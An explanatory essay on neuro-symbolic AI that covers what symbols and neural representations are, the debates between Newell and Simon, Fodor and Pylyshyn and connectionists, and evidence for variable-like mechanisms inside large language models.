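# Symbols in neuro-symbolic AI: can people read what a neural network has learned?

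## What are symbols, concepts and neural representations?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the examples in its training data. Symbolic AI uses logic to derive conclusions from statements that people write down, such as "if the light is red, stop". Networks work well with photographs, sound and ordinary prose, but their internal codes are long lists of numbers that nobody designed and few people can read. Rules are easy to read, but something has to supply the facts they apply to, such as whether the light is red.

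The term "neuro-symbolic AI" covers many kinds of system, some of which couple their neural and symbolic parts tightly and others loosely. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) defines it strictly as learning in a neural network joined in a principled way to symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether thought needs symbols or whether symbols serve mainly for communication. Some of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary, especially the word "symbol", which can mean anything from a team mascot to a token in a formal calculus.

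### Symbols and the concepts they stand for

*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) defines a concept as an object, a collection of objects or an abstract idea that an intelligent agent can learn and represent. A concept can be as particular as one hockey puck, as general as birds or as abstract as justice. The paper defines a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. The written word "peach" is a symbol, and the class of fruit is the concept it refers to. An agent can have a concept without a symbol for it. Small children, for example, recognise juice and want it before they have a word for it.

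Silver and Mitchell also distinguish an agent's neural code for a symbol, the "symrep", from its code for what the symbol refers to, the "conrep". When a person reads the word "peach", some neural activity encodes the string of letters and other activity encodes the fruit. A person who looks at an actual peach produces the code for the fruit and may also produce the code for the word.

Brain recordings provide some physical evidence for the distinction between symbols and concepts. In experiments that Silver and Mitchell review, people read single nouns in a scanner, and researchers used a program to decode properties of each word from the recorded activity. The program could distinguish longer words from shorter ones 100 to 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, but that information was gone by 300 milliseconds. Information about meaning appeared later and persisted. The program could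 detect whether the word named a living thing at roughly 150 to 200 milliseconds, whether it named something graspable at 200 to 250, and the whole meaning at about 400. Word length is only one property of a word's form, so the early signal is at best part of the code for the symbol. The English "house" and the Portuguese "casa" evoke nearly the same overall pattern, which suggests that the code for the concept makes up most of the recorded activity.

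Artificial networks can also keep the two codes separate. Silver and Mitchell describe one that handles the ten digits, with channels for handwritten images, for spoken words and for the movements of a robot drawing the digit. All the channels connect to a large shared layer, where a pattern of activity stands for the digit itself. Another channel holds the digit's label as ten positions, exactly one of which is on. Switching on the label for two produces the shared pattern for two, just as the spoken word does.

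Silver and Mitchell acknowledge that they use "symbol" very broadly. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose division of signs goes back to 1867, would have called most of their examples signs and kept "symbol" for one kind of sign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, an icon stands for its object through a shared quality, as a portrait does. An index stands for its object through a factual or causal link, as a weathercock does for the wind. A symbol depends on a convention, and words are the standard case. By these definitions, a statue of a politician, which Silver and Mitchell count as a symbol, is largely an icon, and a holiday souvenir is closer to an index.

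The narrower sense of "symbol" is more useful for neural networks. Activity that rises whenever a peach is in view is causally linked to peaches, much as a weathercock is to the wind. If a researcher labels that activity "peach", the label is a symbol, and it works only for those who know the convention. Peirce held that a sign signifies only when it is interpreted, so a label on a unit in a network is useful as a label only if a person or another program can interpret it correctly.

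### Why a single number need not mean anything

A neural representation is a pattern of activity in a network that carries information about an input. Researchers usually write it as a vector, an ordered list of numbers with one number for each unit. Word2Vec, a widely used program that learns these vectors from text, represents "airplane" as 300 numbers.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a neural network can store a concept. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts.

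Suppose a network has to store how sweet, how fuzzy and how large a fruit is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It could store each property as a separate number, so that a peach becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0.4). It could also store three sums, which are sweetness plus fuzz, fuzz plus size, and sweetness plus size. The peach is then (1.4, 1.0, 1.2). No information is lost, because each property can be calculated from the three sums. The sweetness, for example, is (1.4 + 1.2 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.8. But a reader can't work out exactly how sweet or fuzzy the peach is from the 1.4 alone. A kiwi with sweetness 0.6, fuzz 0.8 and size 0.3 has the same first number, since it is stored as (1.4, 1.1, 0.9).

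The rest of the network need not behave any differently under the second scheme. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the point for the vectors that language models use for words. Apply some reversible mixing *M* to the vector, build the reverse mixing *M*⁻¹ into the weights that come next, and the resulting model is identical in what it does. If *W*₁ is the first set of weights, *W*₂ the second and *x* the input, then

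*W*₂ *M*⁻¹ *M* *W*₁ *x* = *W*₂ *W*₁ *x*.

Training rewards only the output, and both versions produce the same output, so nothing in this set-up favours the version in which each number has its own meaning. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes this argument for the special case of rotations and concludes that an individual unit carries no significant information where the argument applies.

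Many layers, however, pass each number separately through a further function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. After such a step, the next weights can no longer simply undo an arbitrary mixing of the numbers. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", which encourages properties of the input to line up with single units but does not guarantee it. In vision networks, some units do respond cleanly to one thing, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in large language models.

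*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether such readable units are an accident by applying random rotations to the representation in a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The rotated versions were as good as the original for telling images apart, but far fewer of their individual units matched a recognisable concept. Training had evidently made single units more meaningful than a random choice of axes would have. So a single unit may mean something, but researchers have to check whether it does.

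Distributed codes help a network generalise, which helps explain why networks use them. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the weight changes that store this fact also alter what the network predicts about gorillas, which is often desirable. A local code, with one unit per animal, needs extra machinery to generalise in this way. However, Hinton and colleagues also observe that a dedicated unit acts as a "handle" that is easy to name, while a pattern seems harder to name. They doubted that this made local codes more efficient, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to read the network.

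### Named concepts with rules on top

One common neuro-symbolic design, described by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, has two parts in sequence. A concept extractor, normally a neural network, takes raw input such as an image and must output a value for each item on a fixed list of named concepts. An inference layer then applies rules to those values to produce the answer. Marconato and colleagues call the named items "concepts" and "symbols" almost interchangeably. In Silver and Mitchell's terms, the name is the symbol, and what it is supposed to pick out in the image is the concept.

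The running example is a self-driving car, in a simplified version of a real task built on dashcam images. The extractor estimates the probability of three concepts, which are pedestrian, red light and green light. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise, so the green light doesn't affect the decision. For a given image, the extractor might put the probability of a red light at 0.9, of a pedestrian at 0.2 and of a green light at 0.1. If it treats the concepts as independent, the probability that there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92.

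Probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems make this kind of calculation, adding up the probabilities of every combination of concepts consistent with an answer. Other systems use a form of logic with degrees of truth. Still others apply the rules only during training, as a penalty for inconsistent outputs, so the finished system can still break them.

This design lets an engineer inspect the intermediate values and report that the car stopped because of a red light. It also lets the engineer reuse the extractor under a different set of rules. Both uses assume that the value called "red light" represents red lights. Engineers seldom train the extractor on labels for these values, because marking every light and pedestrian in thousands of images is expensive. They usually give it only the correct final action, stop or go, so it can learn the wrong meanings while the car still drives correctly.

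### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 1990 paper by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, gave AI researchers their version of an old question, which is how a name is connected to the thing it names. Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have any meaning except the meaning that people read into them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese would look up one unknown word and find only more unknown words. A program that matches and recombines tokens purely by their shape is in the same position. Attaching a camera does not solve the problem, in Harnad's view, because most of the difficulty lies in picking out the right objects from the camera's signal. He proposed building symbols up from the senses. Detectors, most of them learned, would find the features that separate horses from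 donkeys, the word "horse" would name the category they detect, and more complex symbols would be combinations of such names. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for the detectors.

The car's concept extractor looks much like one of Harnad's detectors, but engineers require less of it than he did. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that Harnad wanted intrinsic meaning, which a system's symbols would have without any outside interpreter. For Marconato and colleagues, grounding means that symbols are correctly connected to the world, so the variable named "red light" should consistently track red lights. This weaker sense is enough to judge whether a rule is acting on the right facts, but it leaves open whether the car understands anything about traffic.

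### Three questions that often run together

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) complain in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that work on neuro-symbolic AI mixes two motives for using symbols, the machine's own reasoning and its interaction with people.

Whether a network has symbol-like parts depends on how strictly one defines "symbol-like". Harnad's strict standard required explicit tokens that combine and recombine under explicit rules, in a system that one can interpret as a whole. A thermostat behaves in accordance with a rule about temperature but does not contain that rule explicitly, so Harnad did not consider it symbolic. He judged that the networks of his day also failed, because their patterns did not decompose and recombine in that systematic way. Under a looser standard, a unit or pattern only has to respond reliably to one thing.

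A network might have tidy parts that match no human concept. Elhage and colleagues give the hypothetical case of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, which might rely on some chemical structure that no scientist yet understands. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that the abstractions a learning system forms by itself will match human ones. Conversely, a human concept can be represented without having a part of its own. Sweetness can be recovered exactly from the fruit code, although none of the code's three numbers stands for it.

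The third, practical question is whether people can use symbols to get explanations from the machine and give it advice. This does not strictly require a favourable answer to either of the other questions. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that users supply the concepts they care about, along with positive and negative examples, and that separate classifiers learn to detect them. The system then explains its decisions in those terms, but still makes them using internal codes that no user can read. Such an explanation is an approximation, and a user would want to know how closely it matches the computation behind the decision.

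## Are symbols the building blocks of thought?

The dispute over whether thinking consists of operations on symbols predates today's neural networks. If it does, any network that thinks must contain symbols, and people who want to read the network have to find them. Otherwise, the symbols people attach to a network are only descriptions of it, which may or may not be accurate.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

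Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research, made the best-known case for symbols in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they define a physical symbol system as a machine that stores physical patterns called symbols, joins them into larger structures called expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression "designates" an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system "interprets" an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. For example, a memory address designates the data stored there, and a computer interprets a program by running it.

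Newell and Simon's definition does not mention people or conventions. A memory address works even if nobody understands it, whereas the word "peach" works only among people who know English. Their symbols are therefore not symbols in Peirce's sense, and a machine could be full of them without being readable.

Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. The standard is human intelligence, so the system must be able to act in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

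Newell and Simon knew of no purely logical proof of their hypothesis and said that it could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which remained valuable although many diseases have other causes. The comparison slightly favors the hypothesis, because a single exception would disprove a claim about every intelligent system.

Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was the record of AI programs up to 1975. Chess programs, for instance, had gone from playing by the rules to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology. Researchers had asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then used what they heard to build programs, such as the General Problem Solver, that modelled the human behaviour. Newell and Simon also pointed to the lack of competing theories. The main alternatives, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, were too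 vague to show how any mechanism would produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task.

The symbolic account once lacked competitors, but neural networks are now a detailed, working alternative. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) reports that transformers, the networks behind large language models, already substantially outperformed symbolic and hybrid systems at translation and programming when fully trained on those tasks. The evidence from thinking aloud is also limited, because it covers only the kinds of thinking that people can put into words. A driver deciding how hard to brake to avoid a pedestrian, an example from Silver and Mitchell, could report very little about that decision.

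The necessity claim depends on whether a successful network's own patterns designate things and combine into expressions, which good performance alone can't show. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that every such network contains symbols because it runs on a digital computer, which is a physical symbol system. But the computer's symbols designate numbers and memory locations, not pedestrians, and it would have the same kinds of symbols if it were simulating the weather. Santoro and colleagues mention a complaint by David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that some researchers empty the idea of a symbol by applying it to anything that designates. Newell and Simon wanted to claim more than that, and they separated their hypothesis from the general point that a universal computer can carry out any computation that someone specifies.

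### The systematicity argument

In the 1980s a revival of neural networks, known as connectionism, led some psychologists to propose them as models of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, and researchers still debate their argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree with the connectionists that the mind has states that represent the world. The two sides disagree about whether those states have parts, as sentences have words.

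An older argument for parts started from the premise that people can, in principle, understand endlessly many sentences. Connectionists rejected the premise and pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this a poor reason, because other sentences with clauses inside clauses are easy. But they also offered an argument that requires only short sentences. With Mary as the example, it goes as follows:

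1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. To have a thought is to be in a state that represents what the thought is about.
4. The only good explanation is that the two states have the same parts, arranged differently, and that each part means the same thing in both.
5. So mental representations have parts and a grammar, much as sentences do.
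6. The units of a network have no parts, so a network can represent that John loves Mary and be unable to represent that Mary loves John.
7. So the mind is not a network at the level of thought, although a network may be the machinery on which its symbols run.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone who memorises phrases can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, thought has no such gaps either.

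Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals. They would find it odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical bet. Animals have no words, so the symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn argue for must belong to an internal code rather than to English or any other spoken language. Fodor called this code the language of thought.

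Reasoning shows the same pattern. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." In both cases, a symbol system uses the same operation to take one statement out of a list joined by "and." A network might have one unit for the pair of statements and another for the three, with nothing to ensure that both lead to the same conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that the architecture would even allow a mind to make such inferences only from premises it acquired on a particular day of the week.

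A connectionist might try to fix the problem by giving the network units for roles, so that the thought about John and Mary switches on "John as lover", "loves" and "Mary as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a similar proposal and concluded that the same problem recurs. "John as lover" and "John as loved" are separate units, no more closely related to each other than either is to a unit for having a handle, so a network could have the first without the second.

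This leaves the possibility that a network implements a symbol system. A VAX, a common computer of the time, is physically a network of elements that excite one another and switch at thresholds, but at the level where it processes data, it operates on symbols. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents connectionists with a dilemma. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, their theory isn't an alternative to one. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the internal states of a network that merely implements symbols were useless for understanding mental representation. But if a network did implement a language of thought, someone trying to read it would have structured symbols to find, even if those symbols had no English labels.

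Harnad insisted on explicit rules, but Fodor and Pylyshyn require only the structured data to be explicit. They allow the rules that transform the data to be wired into the machine.

### Replies from connectionists

The first premise to be disputed was that a network's representations have no parts. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. More attempts followed, including Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which use multiplication to bind a word to its role. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several of these models and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Parts that combine by rule make a model look like an implementation of symbols, but without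 them it leaves systematicity unexplained.

Smolensky also denied that a part means the same thing wherever it occurs. A network that learns about coffee from cans with coffee in them will represent coffee differently from one that learns from trees or from people holding cups. He thought a family resemblance between these representations was enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" names the same relation throughout, and nobody had said how similar two relations must be for the inference to hold. This reply works well for strict logical inference but less well for ordinary talk about coffee, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves granted that nobody knows exactly how far natural languages keep the meanings of their parts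 fixed.

The claim that symbols explain systematicity also has a weakness, because a grammar made entirely of symbols can still have gaps. For example, a grammar could list subject phrases and object phrases separately, with "John" only on the subject list. Its speakers could say that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which subject and object phrases have different structures. That supports systematicity as a fact about people, but the explanation now rests on an extra assumption, that the mind uses a single class of phrases for both positions. A connectionist may make an extra assumption too, for instance that training on a world where people both love and are loved produces representations that work in either role. Fodor and Pylyshyn can still object that this makes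 systematicity a result of training rather than architecture, but it is much less clear why that should count against the connectionist explanation.

Santoro and colleagues question how systematic people really are. Adults get only 70 to 90% right on tests that ask them to apply what they have learned to new combinations, even in fairly simple domains. If human systematicity is a matter of degree and depends partly on education, a theory that guarantees perfect systematicity explains something that people don't have. Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply by distinguishing what a person knows from what limited memory and attention allow the person to do. An adult who makes errors in a laboratory task still has no trouble understanding that Mary loves John. But the error rates matter for comparisons between people and machines, because a network that scores 85% on such a test may be no less systematic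 than the people who take it.

Recent replies mostly concern networks trained to generalise to new combinations. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued that a training method called meta-learning for compositionality matches human systematicity and may explain it. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested Lake and Baroni's model and found that it struggles to learn rules even slightly different from those in its training data. They conclude that nobody has yet met the 1988 challenge. Their result is strong evidence against the claims for this model, but it doesn't show that networks in general will fail.

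Passing a behavioural test would not settle the question either. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations and points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn made their claim about representations. A network might pass every behavioural test because its training covered enough cases. Researchers have to examine its internal representations to find out whether it represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" with the same parts.

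### Symbols as descriptions of thinking

Silver and Mitchell argue that thinking happens in distributed neural activity, which they call subsymbolic, and they reject the idea that symbols are the foundation of thought. Symbols characterise this neural activity. They let an agent explain its thinking to others and to itself, and they constrain how it draws inferences and learns.

The architecture they propose has two networks, modeled on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The fast network settles into the code for a concept, the slow one settles into the code for a symbol, and each provides input to the other. When someone sees a peach, the fast network settles first and helps the slow one find the word. If the slow network fails to find it, the person can say that the thing is sweet and round but can't recall its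 name.

Silver and Mitchell illustrate the two kinds of reasoning with marbles. Someone who has two marbles and gets three more might combine mental representations of the two sets to arrive at a set of five, or they might recall the memorised fact that 2 + 3 = 5. They could use either method alone or use one to check the other. Most people can nearly taste peanut butter on a peach when they imagine it, but they can't describe the taste, so imagining it uses only concepts. Working out 1,539 times 20 uses only symbols, because nobody has a feel for numbers that large.

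The multiplication example does not fit well with the hypothesis. If the concept network has no representation of 1,539, then the thinking consists of operations on symbols, and the symbols are not just describing some other process. Silver and Mitchell go further and propose that the brain literally uses its codes for symbols as a language of thought, which might also save energy. A binary code for *N* symbols needs only log₂ *N* digits, so 16 digits are enough for 50,000 words, while the code for a concept such as a tomato involves taste, size and the movements of a grasping hand. They also say that much of reasoning "presumably" takes place in the codes for concepts. Their detailed account supports the claim that thinking can happen without symbols but that some problems require them, which is milder than their headline.

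Some experimental evidence supports the claim that symbols constrain learning. In one study, networks received handwritten digits and arithmetic signs one at a time and had to output the result of the calculation. Networks that also had to identify each digit as it appeared were better at arithmetic than networks that only had to give the result. Accuracy also depended on the format of the answers. One format represented the number 5 as a row of positions with only the fifth switched on, while the other, called a thermometer code, had all of the first five on. Networks trained with the thermometer code calculated more accurately, including on combinations of digits absent from their training data.

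However, a thermometer code is closer to what Peirce called an icon than to a word, because five switched-on positions resemble the quantity five. Silver and Mitchell say that this training in effect teaches the network a particular code for the concept. The comparison between formats suggests that information about what a digit means helps a network, but it gives less reason to think that an arbitrary name would help as much.

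Silver and Mitchell suggest that the slow network explains a decision by replaying the steps the fast network took to reach it. They also report Kahneman's view that the reasons people give for their actions are often not what caused them. Both could be true if the replay is inaccurate. But then a symbolic account of a thought may be fluent and wrong, and the architecture has no mechanism for alerting the listener to the error.

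### What the brain recordings can support

Silver and Mitchell base their hypothesis partly on brain recordings of people reading single nouns. They estimate that the brain takes 250 to 300 milliseconds to get from the symbol to the concept, because the first trace of a word's length appears at 100 to 150 milliseconds and the whole concept at about 400. The length result comes from magnetoencephalography, which can record activity across the brain every millisecond. Using only 50 milliseconds of the signal at a time, a program could determine with 80 to 90% accuracy whether a word had more than four letters. The 400-millisecond figure has independent support, since a large signal of surprise appears at about that time when people read a sentence such as "I put the milk in the yellow".

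Another experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which is slower but shows more precisely where activity occurs. The researchers described each noun by how often it appeared with each of 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "run", in a trillion words of text. A program learned to predict the brain image for a noun from those 25 numbers. The researchers then gave it two nouns and two images that were left out of its training, and it matched them correctly 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So brain activity for nouns must vary in a regular way with what the nouns mean. Silver and Mitchell call this regularity "systematicity", but Fodor and Pylyshyn meant something else by the word. The experiment shows that celery and tomatoes have similar codes, but not how the brain combines the codes for John, Mary and loving into a thought.

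These findings are limited evidence about the role of symbols, because a program that decodes brain activity can find information in the signal that the brain may not use. A long word is also a wide shape on the screen, so the early signal could be a by-product of seeing something wide. Information about length appears in about half a dozen brain regions at once, and Silver and Mitchell acknowledge that little is known about why. To show that the brain uses a signal, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the person's thinking also changed.

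The symbol for a word may persist even though information about the word's length disappears by 300 milliseconds. An internal code that identifies the word "peach" doesn't need to record that the word has five letters, so a test for length could miss it. The late signal is also ambiguous. In the study behind most of the timings, people saw a line drawing of the object along with the noun, so some of the lasting information about meaning may have come from the drawing.

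An even larger problem is that the recordings don't rule out the symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed. Their language of thought is not English, so they would expect "house" and "casa" to produce the same internal symbol. What Silver and Mitchell call the code for a concept could be that symbol, even though the code is spread across the brain, because a VAX computer also spreads a single expression over many places in its physical memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask whether such codes combine according to their structure, and researchers can't determine that from recordings of people reading one noun at a time.

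Silver and Mitchell describe one experiment that comes closer. People read short active and passive sentences, such as one about a dog finding a bone, and a program predicted their brain activity from the internal activity of a language model called BERT. Using these predictions, the program could tell 90% of the time which of two new sentences a person was reading. But a program could tell two sentences apart even if the brain stored neither as an arrangement of parts.

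### Symbols that need an interpreter

Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind object to the definition of a symbol used throughout the debate. They take up Peirce's point that a sign has meaning only for someone who interprets it. A flag stands for a country because people agree that it does, not because of anything in its cotton or ink, so you can't tell whether a pattern is a symbol by examining the pattern alone. They therefore ask how well a system takes part in agreements about meaning, rather than whether it contains symbols. They call this participation symbolic behaviour and list six traits of it in people.

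| Trait | What it involves | Their assessment of AI in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Learning existing conventions and accepting new ones | Common. Large language models could use and conjugate a new verb after reading a definition |
| Constructive | Forming new conventions where they are useful | Some success when prompted, little sign of invention in pursuit of a goal |
| Embedded | Treating a symbol's meaning as dependent on the other symbols around it | Partial. Vectors for words capture relations such as analogies |
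| Malleable | Changing what a symbol means, on purpose | Models followed context but did not decide to redefine anything |
| Meaningful | Using meaning to guide reasoning, and explaining why a step is justified | Little evidence that models understood their own reasoning |
| Graded | Showing all of the above in degrees | Some degree of symbolic behaviour, short of full fluency |

The last column describes models that are five years old, so it says little about current ones. The tests that Santoro and colleagues suggested remain more useful. One is whether a model coins a term, unprompted, to make an explanation clearer. Others are whether agents on a team invent a vocabulary to hide their strategy from opponents, and whether a model constructs a new mathematical concept to prove something. Each test requires the system to treat meaning as something it can set.

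Santoro and colleagues' most direct attack on Newell and Simon also concerns mathematics. They quote the lecture's description of logic as a game with meaningless tokens, and contrast it with the mathematician Paul Cohen's remark that he could never successfully analyse proofs in that way. Cohen's remark is good evidence that mathematicians rely on meaning when they look for a proof, but it is less fair as a criticism of Newell and Simon, because their lecture presents the game as an early stage in the history of the idea. Newell and Simon say that the modern concept of a symbol arrived only in 1956, with a programming technique called list processing, because its symbols designated something.

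Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a theory of thought should explain why someone who can think one thing can also think another, and that the behavioural traits Santoro and colleagues list only describe what needs explaining. Santoro and colleagues accept that some internal mechanism may turn out to be essential, but they want its supporters to show this by building systems that have it and perform better. That is a reasonable demand from engineers, who want a system that works. Psychologists also want to know how people think, which behaviour alone may not reveal, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

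The requirement for an interpreter is hardest to apply to private thought, because a person doing mental arithmetic has nobody to agree with about what the signs mean, as citizens do with a flag. Santoro and colleagues allow that an interpreter can reach an agreement "simply internally", which means that something inside the person has to connect the sign to its meaning and keep the connection stable from one step to the next. Drawing on work on human evolution and child development, they suggest that people acquire this ability by first learning to settle meanings with others and gradually internalising the practice. This would explain where internal symbols come from, but not what form they take in the brain, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about.

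## Do neural networks form symbol-like structure on their own?

Nobody writes symbols into an ordinary neural network, so any it contains must have come from training. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn could only argue about this from the architecture of neural networks. Researchers can now change the internal activity of a trained language model and see how that affects its output.

A network would need three properties to count as symbol-like in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. It would have variables separate from their values, so that its code for "the one who bites" is the same whoever does the biting. It would recombine its codes in new cases, including combinations absent from its training data. Its codes would also have a causal role, so that changing one changes the output in the way expected from the structure. Decoding alone can't establish this causal role, as with the brain recordings.

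### How a vector can hold a sentence

Suppose a network represents dog as (1, 0) and man as (0, 1). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add the vectors for its words, but then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both become (1, 1), so the sum doesn't show who bites. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

Smolensky's tensor product representation, published in 1990, solves this problem by giving a vector to each element of a structure (a "filler") and to each position (a "role"). Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, and arranging the products in a grid, binds the filler to the role. Suppose the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1). Dog as agent then gives a grid with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and man as patient gives one with a 1 in the bottom right. The sum of the two grids represents "dog bites man".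 The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | "Dog bites man": agent column | "Dog bites man": patient column | "Man bites dog": agent column | "Man bites dog": patient column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In general, if *f* stands for a filler, *r* for its role and ⊗ for this kind of multiplication, the representation is

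*T* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

Multiplying the grid by the agent vector recovers the agent, a step called unbinding. For "dog bites man", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is dog. The same multiplication for "man bites dog" gives (0, 1), which is man.

Unbinding takes more care when the role vectors overlap. If the patient role were (1, 1), the grid for "dog bites man" would have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the agent vector would give (1, 1), a blend of dog and man. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the general procedure of multiplying by a "dual" vector, whose dot product is 1 with the desired role and 0 with every other role. Here the dual vector for the agent is (1, −1), and multiplying the grid by it gives (1, 0), the vector for dog. Every role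 has a dual vector as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

The scheme separates variables from values by construction, since the agent vector is the same whatever fills the role. A whole grid can also be a filler in a larger one, as *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) explains, so the scheme can represent a sentence inside another sentence. But Smolensky proposed it as a way to design networks, and a network trained only to predict text won't necessarily learn anything similar.

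### Variables inside large language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in existing models using puzzles built from random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. One puzzle gives two complete examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the unfinished "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the examples followed ABB, the answer would be "ixe". Because the tokens are random, associations between particular words don't help. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% of these puzzles right after two examples.

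The explanation that Yang and colleagues propose involves attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier position. The better the match, the more of the earlier position's "value" vector it passes on. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads in each, and three groups of heads do most of the work on the puzzle:

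1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the third token of "iac ilege iac", the query matches the key of the first token, because the two tokens are the same. The value that the head passes on mainly carries the first token's position in the example. The output therefore amounts to "same as the first item", or A, whatever the token is.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the puzzle, they draw on the last item of each complete example, where the variable is A, and predict A.
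3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They find the item in the unfinished example that has the role A and pass on its identity, "ks".

In the last stage the variable works as a pointer, like a memory address.

Yang and colleagues tested this account by patching, which means copying activity from one run of the model into another. They paired puzzles in which the same token plays different roles. The third token is an A in "iac ilege iac" and a B in "ilege iac iac". Copying a head's output at that token from the ABB puzzle into the ABA puzzle should push the model from "ks" towards "ixe" if the output encodes the variable, but make no difference if it encodes only the token. Patching had the predicted effect at the third tokens in early layers and at the end of the puzzle in middle layers. They also paired puzzles that had the same rule but swapped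 the tokens in the unfinished example. For these pairs the effect appeared in later layers, as expected for retrieval heads under this account.

The score in these tests measures how far patching shifts the model's preference between the two answers, so a head can have a positive score without changing the answer. Yang and colleagues got stronger evidence by switching heads off in order of their scores. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero for all three groups. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, it took almost all of them to cause the same drop.

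The variables are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two groups are mostly similar when the role is the same, but they also carry some information about the token. Still, a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the activity encodes the rule independently of the tokens. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out a symbolic procedure or approximates one. They note that people also reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same.

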